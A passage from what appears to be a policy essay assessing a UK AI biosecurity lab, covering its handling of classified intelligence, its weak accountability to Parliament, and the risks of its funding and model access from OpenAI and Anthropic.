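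The lab's scientists cannot safely put classified intelligence into a commercial model unless it runs on a classified network, as OpenAI's models do at Los Alamos. Nothing in the British announcement suggests a similar arrangement, and without one the lab will not be able to use its best AI models on its most secret information.

AIBL probably needs less secret information than the Chem-Bio team does. Most of the data for detecting outbreaks comes from hospitals, farms and sewage works, and is private or commercially sensitive rather than classified. Intelligence matters more in choosing which countermeasures to develop. Dstl could often avoid sharing it by asking the lab to work on a particular pathogen without explaining why. A few vetted scientists could handle the cases where the reason affects the design, for example if an attacker seems to be altering a bacterium to resist a certain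 antibiotic. Requiring Developed Vetting for everyone at the lab, as AISI now does for the Chem-Bio team, would be a mistake.

Accountability looks like the more serious weakness. The Cabinet Office published the founding document, and the Chancellor, the security minister and the AI minister put their names to the Treasury's release, but none of them has said who will answer to Parliament if the lab wastes its money or misses an outbreak. The Freedom of Information Act normally covers an independent non-profit only if public bodies own all of it or ministers add it to the Act's list. Outsiders have learnt a lot about British security vetting from auditors' reports and freedom of information replies, but they may not be able to learn as much about AIBL. An advisory committee won't solve this, since its advice can usually be ignored. The government could make its grant conditional on published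 accounts, a named minister and regular review by the National Audit Office.

### Should AI developers support the lab?

OpenAI and Anthropic make the models that may raise the risk of a biological attack, and are now helping to pay for protection against one. The objection is partly that this looks bad, but also that both companies gain a good deal in reputation for a modest outlay. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion. Its maximum contribution, about $134 million, is around 1% of that even at full price.

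The lab could also become dependent on AI companies. If it builds its detection system around one company's model, it will have to pay full price when the credits run out, or rebuild the system. Its scientists may hesitate to criticise a developer that can withdraw their access. They may also prefer solutions that use a lot of AI, when better hospital ventilation might do more good for the money.

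People also move between these companies and government. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. There is no evidence that he influenced the agreement, but the public cannot check because the government has not published the terms.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* replies in effect that the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as those available to attackers. This argument is strong because the models will exist whether or not AIBL uses them, so refusing the offer would weaken the defenders without making any attacker's job harder. Very few organisations can supply models of this quality, and a lab that refused to deal with any company whose products carried some biological risk would have to do without frontier AI. It is also fair for companies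 that may add to a danger to contribute to reducing it. A compulsory levy would be fairer, since a company could not choose the amount or pay in its own product.

The argument about defenders' tools works because AIBL uses the models and does not judge them. A hospital can likewise accept a discount from a drug company because it does not decide whether the company's drugs are safe. If ministers later asked AIBL to test models for danger, it would be assessing its own suppliers, and the argument would not resolve that conflict of interest. Ministers should leave that testing to AISI, which also depends on developers for access but does not receive £200 million of support from them.

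The lab can limit its dependence on any one company by designing its software to let it swap models. Google DeepMind is a possible alternative. It has a bioresilience programme with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, but it has so far said only that it "will look to" give AIBL access to its models. Open-weight models could do some of the routine work, and no company could withdraw them.

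The government should also publish its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out prices if it must. Outsiders could then see whether either company can end the lab's access at short notice, read its scientists' questions or delay a paper that makes a model look bad.
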